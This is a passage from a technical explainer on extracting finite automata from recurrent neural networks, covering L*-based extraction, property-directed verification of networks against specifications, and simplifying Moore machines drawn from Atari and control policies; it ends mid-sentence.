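Of the seven counterexamples the search found for the email network, three were errors by the network and four were errors by the machine. L\* has no information about the task, so it treats them all alike. Someone has to supply the correct verdicts, either by judging each string or by writing a specification that a program can check during learning.

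Some of the network's errors never appear as counterexamples. The door network that ignores closes wrongly accepts "a c o", but L\* queries this sequence while filling in its table and copies the network's answer into the machine. The two then agree on the wrong answer, so the error can only be found by inspecting the machine.

Weiss and colleagues did this with a GRU they had trained to predict the next symbol in strings with three kinds of bracket and the letters a, b and c. They counted a string as accepted if the network gave every symbol and the end marker a probability of at least 1 per cent. After 128 seconds, L\* had produced a 26-state machine that handled many nestings correctly. The next counterexample was "[([])]", a valid string that the network accepts, but the machine L\* built after it had 47 states. Weiss and colleagues followed its transitions to one of the new accepting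 states and obtained "[([a]])", a wrongly nested string that the network also accepts.

The path also suggests where the error starts. Letters don't affect whether the brackets balance, so reading one should leave the machine in the same state. In the 47-state machine, a letter on this path leads to a different state. This is more useful than a single misclassified string because the person repairing the network can look at how letters inside brackets affect its memory.

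### Why extraction times out

Extraction never produced a usable machine for the email network. After 178 seconds, L\* proposed a machine with 134 states, which agreed with the network on the training strings at a rate close to chance. The next counterexample took 4.43 seconds to find, and L\* was still adding it to its table when it reached the 400-second limit. The email rule itself needs only 13 states, but Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small DFA could represent what the network had learned.

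The counterexamples support the same conclusion. The network accepts "5x.nem" but rejects "0ch.nom" and "9s.not". The machine L\* built after seeing "5x.nem" wrongly accepted "0ch.nom", and the next machine, built to correct that, wrongly accepted "9s.not". A DFA needs extra states to represent errors this irregular, because its size depends on how regular the errors are rather than how many there are. Suppose a door network follows its rule except that it accepts the single forbidden log "a c o". The smallest DFA for this network has seven states instead of three, because it has to keep track of whether the log so far is exactly the start of "a c o". A network that ignores every close makes infinitely many errors, but its DFA still has three states.

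A systematic fault can therefore produce a small machine even when the network does badly. In *Extracting deterministic finite automata from RNNs via hyperplane partitioning and learning*, Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud trained an LSTM to recognise strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s. It got only 83 per cent of strings right, but the four-state machine they extracted from it had a fidelity of 100 per cent. The network accepted all the valid strings, and half of the strings it accepted were invalid. Accepting every string of even length would give exactly these figures on the strings they tested, so the network had probably learned little more than to check whether the length was even. That rule needs only two states, and the other two presumably handle exceptions.

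Two more of Weiss and colleagues' networks fall between these extremes. Both had scored 100 per cent on 20,000 training and 2,000 test strings:

- One had to accept strings in which the digits 1 to 5 appear in order, with letters scattered among them. L\* proposed the correct seven-state machine within 9.5 seconds. The search went on for another 85 seconds and then found that the network accepts "aca11", which contains no 2, 3, 4 or 5. The last machine had 118 states.
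- The other had to accept simple lists in square brackets. It also accepts some lists that never close. A correct machine needs six states, and the extraction reached 441.

Both of the large machines agreed with their networks on all the training strings and on at least 99.9 per cent of random strings. Nobody could read the machines, but they do show that each network's rule is much more complicated than the task.

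Giving the extraction more time helps little. In the extended version, Weiss and colleagues extracted machines from 40 networks that averaged only 74 to 79 per cent on tests of ten-state, ten-symbol languages. Raising the time limit from 50 to 1,000 seconds increased the average machine size from 113–141 states to 728–830, but fidelity on the training strings rose by only four to six percentage points. The search for counterexamples took less than 1.5 seconds on average. Most of the time went into filling the observation table, and every 1,000-second extraction spent at least 314 seconds on a single refinement.

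The size of the alphabet makes this worse, because L\* must work out where every symbol leads from every state. For the 134-state email machine and its 38 symbols, that means 5,092 transitions. Each new column in the table then requires about that many more runs of the network. Long counterexamples also slow L\* down. When Weiss and colleagues sampled strings from the three-bracket network's own predictions, the first counterexample had 57 symbols, and L\* did not propose another machine within 400 seconds.

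A time-out is not always evidence of a bad network. A large extracted machine points to a faulty network only if the task is known to need a small one. Wickramasinghe and colleagues trained an LSTM on the language of strings whose fifth symbol from the end is 1. A DFA for this language has to remember the last five symbols, which takes 32 states. The LSTM was 99 per cent accurate, but after ten seconds the extraction had reached only 28 states and a fidelity of 68 per cent.

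### What later methods have improved

Several later methods improve the search for counterexamples. In *Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Muškardin, Aichernig and colleagues (2022) ignore the network's hidden states and use the machine extracted so far to choose the next test sequences. This method found counterexamples to machines that other extraction methods had accepted.

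*Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers* (Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig, 2023) describes the same group's winning entry in a 2023 competition on extracting simple models from recurrent networks and transformers. For one network, the group found an 18-state machine with an error rate of 0.0002 per cent on unseen validation data. A stronger search still found many counterexamples, and the machine grew substantially. They suspect that the network had learned a regular language imperfectly. On another network, learning did not terminate, and letting it run longer did not produce a more accurate machine.

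Wickramasinghe and colleagues made the splitting of regions cheaper. When two hidden vectors h₁ and h₂ need separating, they skip the support vector machine and place a flat boundary halfway between them, at right angles to the line that joins them. A vector x falls on one side or the other according to the sign of

(h₂ − h₁) · (x − (h₁ + h₂)/2).

This was significantly faster for both LSTMs and GRUs, and 25 of the 27 machines extracted from LSTMs had 100 per cent fidelity. But the networks had only 16 units, and the alphabets had only two or three symbols. A faster search also helps little with networks like the email one, where most of the time is spent on the observation table. For these, Weiss and colleagues suggest more efficient variants of L\*, such as the TTT algorithm.

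Irregular errors remain an obstacle. Weiss and colleagues describe the problem as L\*'s intolerance to noise, and learners that tolerate noise now exist. *CEDAR* (2026) uses one called CAPAL, which Chen and colleagues published the same year, to build DFAs from a language model's answers about how to carry out a task. Some of those answers are wrong, and trying the resulting plan in the environment exposes the mistakes. When diagnosing the email network, however, the "noise" is the errors we want to find. A noise-tolerant learner might return a small machine for the network's main rule, but it would drop "25.net" as an exception unless it also recorded what it ignored.

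There has been more progress on large alphabets, at least where many symbols behave alike. In *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025) label each arrow with a range of numbers, so that one arrow can cover infinitely many inputs. They tested this on versions of the Tomita languages that replace the two symbols with numbers from 0 to 10 and from −10 up to 0. Their machines had at most four states and a fidelity of 100 per cent. The method merges recorded traces and does not search for counterexamples, and the user has to divide the inputs into groups beforehand. An email network might treat two letters differently when the rule treats them alike, and putting both letters in one group would hide that error unless the recorded traces happened to include a pair of strings that exposed it.

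## Networks that break a written rule in the same way again and again

A written specification makes it possible to tell the network's errors from those of the machine that L\* proposes, and it can be used long before L\* finishes. In *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models*, Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2022) check every machine that L\* proposes against the specification, then rerun each violation on the network to see whether it makes the same error. Their method, property-directed verification, adapts black-box checking, which Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis published in 2002 as a way to test finite-state systems without looking inside them.

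### Checking every machine on the way

The procedure takes a network R, a specification A written as a DFA, and two small numbers, ε and γ, that set how strict the final test is. It repeats these steps:

1. L\* runs R on sequences until it can propose a machine H.
2. A model checker tests whether L(H) ⊆ L(A).
3. If the inclusion fails, the checker returns a sequence w that H accepts and A rejects, and the procedure runs w on R. If R accepts w, the procedure stops and reports a violation. If R rejects w, the counterexample is spurious, and L\* uses it to refine H.
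4. If the inclusion holds, the procedure draws random sequences and looks for one that R accepts and H rejects. L\* uses any such sequence to refine H. If there is none, the procedure stops and reports "satisfied".

For the door network that ignores closes, the first machine from L\* rejects every log that contains an o, so it passes the inclusion check. Random sampling soon finds "a o", and L\* uses it to build a machine that has the faulty transition after a close. The inclusion check now fails and returns "a c o". The network accepts that log, so the procedure reports a violation.

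Spurious counterexamples also help refine the extracted machine. Suppose the rule forbids opening a door that is already open, and the network has learned it. The network accepts the empty log and all three one-symbol logs, so L\* proposes a single-state machine that accepts everything. The inclusion check finds "o o" by searching a tiny graph, without random sampling. The network rejects "o o", so L\* adds a state.

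Checking early saves time only if faults appear in machines much smaller than the complete one. For an elevator system, Meinke and Sindhu found that black-box checking discovered a bug in 0.003 to 7 per cent of the time needed to learn the full model. That figure comes from one benchmark. *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection* (2025) tested it on 77 models of real protocol implementations and embedded controllers.

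### What "satisfied" guarantees

A reported violation is certain, because the procedure has run the sequence on the network and the specification forbids it. A result of "satisfied" is weaker. It means that, with confidence at least 1 − γ, a randomly drawn sequence violates the specification with probability below ε.

The number of draws this takes depends on the inequality used. Khmelnitsky and colleagues start from Hoeffding's. Let p be the true probability that a random sequence is an error, and suppose that m of n independent draws are errors. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the observed share can stray from p:

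P(|m/n − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to γ and solving for n gives

n = ln(2/γ) / (2ε²).

If none of the n draws is an error, then m/n = 0, and p is below ε with the required confidence.

The 2020 preprint swaps ε and γ in this formula, and so does the proof in the journal version, although the algorithm there is correct. The error doesn't affect the experiments, which set both to 0.0005, but it could mislead someone who chose different values. With ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.05, the correct formula gives about 1.84 million draws and the swapped one gives about 1,520.

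When both parameters are 0.0005, the formula from Hoeffding's inequality requires 16.6 million draws. This is far more than necessary, because the inequality covers every possible error count, while the procedure stops only when it finds no errors. For that case, the simpler argument from (1 − ε)ᴺ is enough, and the comparisons between a machine and the network used it in practice. The first comparison takes about 16,600 draws.

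### The 138 synthetic checks

Khmelnitsky and colleagues tested this by generating 30 random DFAs with up to 30 states and five symbols, and training an LSTM on each. They kept only networks that got more than 95 per cent of their training sequences right. For each network, they wrote up to five specifications by turning some of the DFA's rejecting states into accepting ones. Each specification therefore allows everything the network should accept and more, so any violation is also an error on the original task.

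They compared property-directed verification with two simpler methods on the resulting 138 pairs of network and specification. The first, statistical model checking, is random testing with a guarantee. It runs randomly drawn sequences on the network and looks for a violation, without building a machine. (Probabilistic model checking is a different method, which computes probabilities from a model.) The second, extract-then-check, extracts a complete machine before checking it against the specification. Each run was limited to ten minutes.

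| Method | Specifications with a violation found | Mean time | Mean length of counterexample | Mean runs of the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property-directed verification | 109 | 21 s | 11 | 28,318 |
| Random testing | 122 | 92 s | 111 | 286,063 |
| Extract-then-check | 30 | 444 s | 7 | 3,701,916 |

Extract-then-check did badly because it spent time on details irrelevant to the specification. Its final machines averaged 319 states, compared with 26 for property-directed verification. Extract-then-check produced the shortest counterexamples, but for only 30 specifications, which were probably the easy ones.

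Random testing found the most violations, including violations of at least 13 specifications for which property-directed verification found none. This is compatible with the guarantee, which allows errors rarer than ε. If one sequence in 10,000 is an error, 16,600 draws will miss every error about one time in five, while 286,000 draws will almost certainly include one. However, random testing could hardly ever have certified that a network met its specification, because 16.6 million draws take about an hour and a half at the average pace in the table.

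For diagnosis, the length of the counterexamples matters more than their number. A person can read an 11-symbol counterexample and try deleting symbols from it by hand. A random string of 111 symbols also proves that the network is wrong, but it does little to show why.

The number of violations the procedure finds also depends on how the random words in step 4 are generated. Khmelnitsky and colleagues compared three methods in a separate test with a five-minute limit. Plain random words led to 94 violations, and words sampled with the help of the current machine led to 109. Searching for words on which the network's output was close to the border between accept and reject led to 30. However, when words are sampled from the machine, ε refers to words as that machine generates them, and the adjustments made to avoid repeated words break the independence that the derivation assumes.

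### Loops that repeat an error

One of the counterexamples was "a b c e e", which the network accepted and the specification rejected. In the extracted machine, "a b c e" is a loop, so repeating it leaves the machine in the same state. This suggests that the network may violate the specification on every string of the form (a b c e)ⁿ e. Khmelnitsky and colleagues ran the network on these strings for every n from 1 to 100, up to a length of 401 symbols, and it wrongly accepted all of them.

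They then automated the search for such faulty flows:

1. Build the product of the machine and the specification.
2. Split the counterexample w into a beginning w₁ and a remainder w₂, in every possible way. For each loop ℓ that starts from the pair of states reached by w₁, form the sequences w₁ℓⁿw₂ for n from 1 to 100.
3. Run them on the network. If more than 20 of the 100 are violations, declare a faulty flow.

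Because the specification is one half of the product, going round a loop returns it to the same state too. It therefore rejects every sequence in the family, and the runs only need to check whether the network keeps accepting them. The procedure found faulty flows for 81 of the 109 counterexamples (74 per cent).

That figure is good evidence that most of these violations weren't isolated accidents, but weaker evidence that the loops explain them. This is partly because the threshold is so low that a network accepting a third of all long sequences at random would nearly always meet it.

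The door example shows another difficulty, which is that the procedure can find loops unrelated to the fault. The counterexample "a c o" yields the family a cⁿ o, whose loop does contain the fault. But the product also stays in its starting pair when it reads c, so the procedure would find the family cⁿ a c o as well. Closing the door before anyone has authorised anything is harmless, and the network would accept these logs only because each ends in "a c o". Deleting symbols shows which loop contains the fault, because the violation remains without the leading c's but disappears without the c between a and o.

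### Links between people who never met

The same method found errors in seven networks trained on records of human contact. An infection can pass along a chain of people only if each meeting comes after the one before. If Ann met Ben at nine and Ben met Carla at ten, then Ann–Ben–Carla is a valid chain, but Carla–Ben–Ann is not. Khmelnitsky and colleagues used datasets of real meetings in households, workplaces, a high school, a hospital and a conference, and trained one LSTM per dataset to recognise valid chains. The training data contained valid chains of 5 to 15 people and invalid chains made by adding random breaks to valid ones. Average test accuracy was 99 per cent.

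The specification ignored when people met and allowed any chain in which each person had met the next at some point. All seven networks violated it, which they could do only by accepting a step between two people who had never met.

| Method | Length of counterexample | States in machine | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property-directed verification | 2 in every case | 2 in every case | 0.41 s |
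| Random testing | 2 to 71 | no machine | 0.48 s |
| Extract-then-check | 2 in every case | 36 to 328 | 656 s |

A two-symbol counterexample is about as clear as a diagnosis can be, because it identifies the pair of people the network has wrongly linked. With the 71-symbol counterexample from the conference data, somebody would have to go through 70 steps to find the bad one. The two-state machines don't explain the networks, since two states can't represent who met whom in a hospital. They only suggested possible counterexamples, which took little compute, and the evidence for the result comes from rerunning those on the network.

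The networks were never shown a valid chain shorter than five people, so they may accept a pair because of how they treat very short inputs in general, rather than because they learned a false link. Putting the same pair into an otherwise valid chain of ten people would test this. A violation of this specification is always a chain that the network accepts but should reject, so it can reveal only wrong links, although Khmelnitsky and colleagues write that the counterexamples also revealed overlooked ones.

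Finding overlooked links requires the reverse check. One writes an automaton for the sequences the network must accept, uses its complement as the specification and inverts the network's outputs. Khmelnitsky and colleagues use this check to test robustness, for example whether a network that accepts a protocol log still accepts it after someone inserts a few meaningless messages. All the networks they tested this way had reached 100 per cent accuracy, and all passed.

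### Learning the errors instead of the network

A faulty flow describes one family of violations, but a network may have several. In *Property Checking with Interpretable Error Characterization for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Mayr, Yovine and Visca (2021) use L\* to learn an automaton for all the sequences that the network accepts and the specification forbids. To answer a membership question, a program runs the sequence on the network and checks it against the specification. Nobody has to build the product, and the specification needn't be an automaton. It can be a grammar for nested parentheses or even a second network. With a second network, the result describes where the two networks disagree.

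If the learned automaton accepts any sequence, the network certainly violates the specification, because L\* creates an accepting state only after finding a real sequence that violates it. Other sequences the automaton accepts are predicted violations, which need to be checked by running the network on them. If the automaton accepts nothing, the network probably satisfies the specification, up to a chosen error ε and confidence level.

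For the door network that ignores closes, the finished automaton would be the five-row product table from the first section, with "violation" as its only accepting state. But L\* would have trouble starting, because no one-symbol log is a violation. Its first automaton would accept nothing, and only a random draw that happened to be a violation, such as "a c o", could expose the mistake. Property-directed verification can find "a c o" by searching the machine. Compared with that method, learning the errors directly describes errors more fully if they are common enough to sample, but is more likely to miss rare ones.

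Mayr and colleagues tested the method on a network that modelled the behaviour of a web shop. They had planted forbidden sequences in its training data, and the network scored 100 per cent on 16,000 test sequences. One rule forbade buying with an empty cart. The learned automaton showed that the network allowed a customer to open a session, list the products and buy with nothing in the cart. It also showed that listing the products in an open session led to a violation every time. Finding the first violation of this rule took one to four seconds on average, but learning the full automaton took two to three minutes. Extracting a machine for the network itself took only 8 to 36 seconds, so a description of the errors isn't necessarily simpler than a description of the network.

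The next example is an error that nobody planted, in a network that detects anomalies in the logs of a distributed file system. The network was trained only on normal logs, and it labelled a log as normal if it gave the whole log a probability above 2 × 10⁻⁷. Thirteen types of message never occurred in normal logs, so the rule was that any log containing one of them is anomalous. On 33,600 test logs, the network never labelled an anomalous log as normal. Yet the learned automaton revealed logs that the network labelled as normal despite a forbidden message among the first two entries. The fixed threshold is a likely cause. A log's probability is a product with one factor per message, so a very short log can stay above the threshold even if one of its messages is extremely improbable.

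Learning the errors directly also avoided a false alarm with a network trained on the behaviour of a car's cruise control. The network had to respect a rule about when braking may occur. Extract-then-check produced several machines that broke the rule, but every counterexample was spurious. Mayr and colleagues drew two million further sequences for each of those machines and found no violation by the network. Learning the errors directly gave an empty automaton every time, meaning it found no violations, and took less than a second.

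### Asking about one kind of input

An automaton that describes all of a network's errors can be too large to read easily. To reduce this problem, Ghosh and Neider's tool LEXR, presented in *A Formal Language Approach to Explaining RNNs* (2020), lets the user choose a region of inputs and describes what the network accepts within it. Both the region and the description are formulas in linear temporal logic, which has operators for "next" (X), "at some point" (F), "always" (G) and "until" (U). Suppose a network accepts exactly the strings made up of a single repeated letter, a or b. If the user asks about strings that contain an a (F a), LEXR should return G a, which means that the strings the network accepts in that region consist only of a's.

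LEXR repeatedly uses a solver to find the smallest formula that fits all the examples collected so far, then compares the formula with the network on random sequences. Any disagreement becomes a new example. If there is none, LEXR returns the formula, whose error is below ε with the chosen confidence, as in the methods above. The experiments set ε to 0.05, which takes only 74 sequences in the first round but allows the formula to disagree with the network on nearly 5% of random sequences.

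One of the networks recognised email addresses and had a test accuracy of 99.97 per cent. Ghosh and Neider used LEXR to find which strings beginning with a digit the network accepts. A valid address has to begin with a letter, so the answer should have been "none". Instead LEXR returned X X X X X followed by the symbol for a dot, which means that the sixth symbol is a dot. This formula describes the network poorly and doesn't even require the string to begin with a digit. But LEXR arrived at it because the network accepted several randomly drawn strings that began with a digit, and those strings are confirmed errors.

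Another network was supposed to accept only strings in which b immediately follows every a, and it classified its whole test set correctly. LEXR returned a different formula from the expected one because the network accepted a 34-symbol string in which c follows one of the a's.

LEXR's small formulas were less accurate than automata extracted for the same email questions, but those automata had more than 100 states on average. For three of twelve questions about a parentheses network, LEXR ran out of time and returned formulas that were right only 54 per cent of the time on average. The logic it uses also cannot express some rules, such as that the number of 1s is even, so LEXR could not have explained the parity network. And because the user chooses the region, LEXR does not reveal errors that nobody thinks to ask about.

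### The point after which failure is unavoidable

Work on software testing offers another way to shorten a description of errors. Yaacov, Weiss and colleagues (2025) designed the automata in *Automata Models for Effective Bug Pattern Description* for ordinary programs, not neural networks. Their running example is an online shop that crashes when a customer adds a certain product twice and then removes it. An exact automaton for the failing tests would also have to record what developers already know, such as that every test opens a session, logs in and ends at the checkout.

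A failure explanation is an automaton that must accept every failing test and reject every passing one, but may do anything with sequences that are not valid tests. It can therefore be much smaller than an exact automaton, which must also reject all invalid sequences. For example, it can check only for "add, add, remove" in that order. For 27 control programs from lithography machines, the exact automata had between 7 and 37 states, and the failure explanations had between 2 and 9.

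A failure explanation can still point to the wrong moment. Suppose that adding and then removing a product corrupts the cart, but the wrong error message appears only at the checkout. A test that stops before the checkout passes, so a failure explanation must reject it and can signal the error only at the checkout. An eventual failure explanation may also accept passing tests that will fail however they continue, so it can signal the error at the removal, when failure becomes unavoidable. When Yaacov and colleagues delayed every error in the control programs by three steps, the eventual failure explanations were often exactly three states smaller than the failure explanations, because they didn't need states to count the delay.

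An eventual failure explanation would have to reject "a c" for the door network that ignores closes, because the possibility of a later failure is not enough. After "a c", the network will make an error if the next symbol is o, but a new authorisation would put it right.

The definitions of these automata assume that once a test fails, every longer version of it fails too. That is reasonable for a controller that has crashed a robot, but it doesn't hold for a neural network classifier. For example, the email network that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav trained wrongly accepts "25.net" but could still correctly reject a longer string that starts with it. Using these automata on a classifier would first require redefining failure, for example by counting a sequence as failed once the network misclassifies one of its prefixes.

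## What Atari and control policies rely on when they succeed

Most of the machines described so far helped to explain errors. Success needs explaining too, because a network may do well for a reason that stops holding when conditions change. A network that plays an Atari video game receives the screen image, keeps a memory of the game so far and chooses a joystick action. Researchers call such a network a policy and usually train it by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to raise the score. Some policies reach the highest score the game allows. When a group at Oregon State University extracted machines from policies for seven Atari games, every machine could keep its score with a fixed sequence of actions that did not depend on the screen. Anyone watching such high-scoring policies play would assume that they follow the ball or the enemies and react.

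### Turning a policy into a Moore machine

To learn such a policy, L\* would need an alphabet with a symbol for every possible screen image. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, instead make both the observations and the memory finite. At each step, the policy reduces the image oₜ to a list of features fₜ, chooses an action aₜ from its hidden state hₜ, and updates the hidden state:

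aₜ = π(hₜ), hₜ₊₁ = δ(fₜ, hₜ).

The features and the hidden state can both take infinitely many values. To discretise them, Koul and colleagues use autoencoders, which are networks that learn to reproduce their input after squeezing it through a narrow layer, the bottleneck. In a quantised bottleneck, each unit can only hold −1, 0 or 1. If E is the part of the autoencoder before the bottleneck and D the part after it, the whole computes

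b(x) = D(quantise(E(x))).

Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, which would stop gradient descent from working. Training therefore computes gradients as if rounding left the value unchanged, a method called the straight-through estimator. The usual activation function, tanh, is also a problem because it rises steeply through zero, so units rarely settle there. Koul and colleagues replace it with 1.5 tanh(x) + 0.5 tanh(−3x), which is flat around zero.

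The extraction has five steps:

1. Run the trained policy and record its features and hidden vectors. For Atari, each run follows the policy for a while and then takes a random action 30 per cent of the time, so that the record covers more situations.
2. Train one autoencoder on the features and another on the hidden vectors.
3. Insert both into the policy, so that everything it sees and remembers has to pass through a bottleneck.
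4. If the score drops, fine-tune the altered network until it gives each action nearly the same probability as the original did.
5. Run the altered network and write down every transition. Each distinct memory code becomes a state, each distinct observation code becomes an input symbol, and the chosen action becomes the state's output.

A memory bottleneck of 64 units allows about 3 × 10³⁰ codes, but Pong used only about 380 of them.

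Koul and colleagues first tested the method on artificial tasks whose smallest correct machine they knew. After minimisation, they recovered that machine exactly in eleven of twelve cases. In the twelfth, which had the narrowest bottlenecks, they got 50 states instead of ten. Bottleneck width also mattered for the Tomita language of strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s. The network was 100 per cent accurate, but an eight-unit bottleneck produced a machine with 115 states and 96 per cent accuracy, while a 16-unit bottleneck produced the correct four states. A bottleneck that is too narrow can therefore make a network look less accurate and more complicated than it is.

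### What the smallest machines seemed to show

Minimisation reduced the machines for six Atari games to at most 33 states each, from more than 2,000 in some cases. The machine for Pong had three or four states and still reached the maximum score of 21. Each observation symbol led to the same next state regardless of the current one, so the action depended only on the latest observation. Koul and colleagues concluded that the Pong policy did not need its memory.

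The Bowling machine, by contrast, had only one observation symbol, so nothing on the screen could affect its actions. It went through an opening sequence of actions and then repeated a loop. The machine for Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a road, had a single state and always moved up.

In Bowling, every screen image received the same code, so the recurrent part of the altered network got identical input at every step. The altered network still scored 60, the same as the original, without fine-tuning. This is unusually direct evidence that the network itself does not rely on the screen to play Bowling.

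An extracted machine can misrepresent the original policy, as it did in Breakout. The original network scored 773, but the machines scored between 377 and 423. Koul and colleagues traced the lower scores to one rare moment, when the player has cleared the first board and must press the fire button to continue. The network with the bottleneck never pressed it, so it ran out of time. The bottleneck had lost the information that the original policy uses at that point, so someone who examined only the machine would wrongly conclude that the original policy gets stuck there.

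### How minimisation hides decisions

In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021) found that they could learn little more from the minimal machines because minimisation had merged states with different meanings. In the minimal machine for Ms. Pac-Man, for example, a single state has outgoing arrows for four very different situations: the start of the game with some ghosts not yet out, a later moment with no ghost nearby, another with a ghost very close, and the end of the game with few dots left.

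Minimisation can change whether a policy appears to use its observations. A decision point is a state from which different observations lead to different next states. The full machine for Boxing had 1,274 states and no decision points, so it went through the same chain of states in every run. After minimisation it had 19 states, all of them decision points, and appeared to react to the screen at every step.

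Minimisation can merge many states because most cells of the transition table are blank. The Boxing machine has 1,274 states and 1,270 observation symbols, or about 1.6 million combinations, and the runs fill roughly one cell per state. The minimisation algorithm, which Paull and Unger published in 1959, is designed for incomplete tables and can fill the blanks in whatever way allows the most merging. Two states with the same action can merge unless the recorded runs show a conflict between their futures, and such conflicts are rare because hardly any observation occurs twice. After merging, the machine's state no longer identifies its position in the chain, so the machine needs the observations to determine it.

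This also explains how the Pong policy could seem to need no memory. The Pong machine that Danesh and colleagues extracted has 383 states and 369 observation symbols, so almost every moment of the game has its own state and its own observation. Either one identifies the moment, so a machine can look up the action from the screen alone or from memory alone. The minimal machine shows that the screen is enough on the recorded game, but not which of the two the network uses.

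In Lunar Lander, where the player lands a spacecraft under varying conditions, minimisation also lowered the score. One full machine scored 204.9 and its minimal version scored 147. An equivalent machine would have scored about the same, so the filled-in blanks probably hurt performance when new landings reached them.

### Reducing a machine to its decision points

Danesh and colleagues therefore start from the full machine and simplify only the drawing, in ways that leave its decisions visible:

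- Fixed sequences: where each state has only one successor, they replace the whole chain with a single arrow labelled with its length.
- Loops: some loops look as if an observation decides when to leave them, although the run goes round them a fixed number of times. They count the passes in a further run and write the loop out as part of the sequence.
- Parallel arcs: if several observations lead from one state to the same next state, they merge the arrows into one and label it with the number of observations.
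- Start and end: a person marks the periods in which actions have no effect on the game, and one arrow replaces each of them.

The states that remain are the decision points. A Bowling machine with 630 states had five. A deterministic game produces the same run every time, so its machine can have a decision point only if the run returns to an earlier state and leaves it by a different transition.

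Unrolling a loop into a fixed number of steps assumes that the policy is counting. If the ball always takes twelve steps to arrive, a policy that waits for the ball produces the same record as one that counts to twelve.

The version of the Pong machine with wider codes had 384 states, and the reductions left one decision point. The run reached it once per round and then entered one of three loops, each of which won the point with much the same "kill shot". To find out what the choice depended on, Danesh and colleagues developed differential attention. It compares two screen images, o₁ and o₂, that led to different branches. For each unit f of the observation code that differs between them, it assigns every pixel i a share of the difference:

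Sᵢ = (o₁ᵢ − o₂ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂oᵢ (o₂ + α(o₁ − o₂)) dα.

The integral averages the effect of pixel i on f (before rounding) along a straight path from one image to the other. This is integrated gradients, an existing method that normally compares an image with a blank or noisy one. The pixels' shares add up exactly to f(o₁) − f(o₂), and a pixel that is identical in both images gets zero. The final map averages the size of these shares over all the units that differ.

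For Pong, the map highlighted the ball and the tips of the paddles. The two images were almost identical, and on close inspection they differed because the ball's starting position shifts very slightly between odd and even rounds. There was no apparent reason to play the two kinds of round differently, so the map is weak evidence that the policy watches the right things.

### Deleting branches and measuring the score

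An attention map shows which pixels affected a choice, but not whether the choice mattered. Danesh and colleagues test whether it mattered by functional pruning. At each decision point, they go through the branches from least to most used. They delete one, send the machine down the most frequent branch whenever it would have taken the deleted one, and play the game again. If the score drops by no more than a set tolerance, the branch stays deleted. Otherwise they restore it.

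Unlike minimisation, pruning is meant to change the policy's behaviour. Danesh and colleagues compare the branches it removes to a driver's habit of choosing between two equally good routes to a shop by whether the temperature is odd or even. The habit affects which route the driver takes, but the driver would arrive just as well without it.

The table shows their results for the narrower of the two code sizes they tried on each task.

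| Task | States before pruning | Decision points before | Decision points after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 383 | 0 | 0 | 21 | 21 |
| Boxing | 1,274 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Bowling | 608 | 5 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Breakout | 2,479 | 4 | 0 | 404 | 404 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 728 | 43 | 0 | 3,060 | 3,060 |
| Seaquest | 2,167 | 46 | 0 | 2,580 | 2,580 |
| Space Invaders | 1,700 | 102 | 0 | 1,820 | 1,820 |
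| CartPole | 7 | 6 | 2 | 500 | 500 |
| Acrobot | 12 | 9 | 2 | −77.1 | −80.7 |
| Lunar Lander | 1,426 | 195 | 184 | 180.4 | 172.2 |

After pruning, none of the seven Atari machines has a decision point left, and none scores lower. The number of decision points before pruning depends partly on the bottleneck. With wider codes, Seaquest had 18 instead of 46 and Space Invaders 35 instead of 102, while Pong had two instead of none. Kolen warned about this kind of dependence on the observer's categories. The count after pruning was zero at both bottleneck sizes, so it is more trustworthy than the counts before pruning.

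The result also holds for policies that play well. Danesh and colleagues repeated the analysis with R2D2, a later learning algorithm, whose policies scored about 381,000 in Seaquest and 51,000 in Space Invaders. In Bowling they did worse, scoring 18 or 19 instead of 60. Pruning again removed every decision point without loss.

### Policies that need their observations

Pruning has a very different effect on the three control tasks. In CartPole, the policy must keep a pole upright on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. The pruned machine keeps two decision points and the full score of 500. It spends most of its time in two states, one that pushes left and one that pushes right. It switches from left to right when the pole's velocity passes a positive threshold, and the switch back depends on both the pole's velocity and its angle. This is a sensible way to slow a falling pole, and a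 person can check it against the physics.

Acrobot consists of two linked rods that hang down, with a motor at the joint between them. The policy has to swing the end of the lower rod up to a certain height. Its pruned machine also has two main states, which apply torque in opposite directions. The policy keeps the torque in one direction until the lower rod cannot rise any further, then reverses it to add to the pull of gravity. Repeating this builds momentum, like a child pumping a swing. The minimal machine for the same policy had three states with arrows between all of them, and Danesh and colleagues could not find a clear description of how it worked.

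In Lunar Lander, pruning removed only 11 of the policy's 195 decision points and lowered the score by about eight points. The remaining branches show that the observations matter, but 184 decisions are too many to summarise in a sentence. Examining them individually was still informative. At the first decision point, the policy chooses between the main, left and right engines according to the craft's horizontal and vertical velocity. At most of the later ones, the distance to the ground has the largest influence.

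### Why a fixed sequence was enough

Each Atari game in these experiments always starts in the same state, and a fixed function T determines each later state from the current state and action, sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, aₜ). A deterministic policy therefore takes the same actions a₀, a₁, a₂, … every time it plays a given game. Replaying that list without looking at the screen produces the same screens and the same score, even if the original policy examined every pixel. CartPole has no such list because the pole starts in a slightly different position each time.

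This makes the Atari result less surprising than it first appears. Danesh and colleagues raise the objection themselves and reply that a network won't necessarily learn a fixed sequence just because one exists. Most of their machines did branch on observations, and it took pruning to show that the branches were unnecessary. The reply has some merit, because cutting a branch produces a new sequence of actions, which was not guaranteed to score as well as the old one.

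But the result is about what a policy must do to get the score, which is not quite the same as what the network does. A machine has no decision points if none of its states had two different successors in the recorded runs. The network may have read every frame and might have reacted to an unfamiliar one, but the runs contained none. The exception is the Bowling policy that Koul and colleagues studied, which did play with constant input.

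The pruned machines should fail as soon as a game departs from its recorded course, for instance if:

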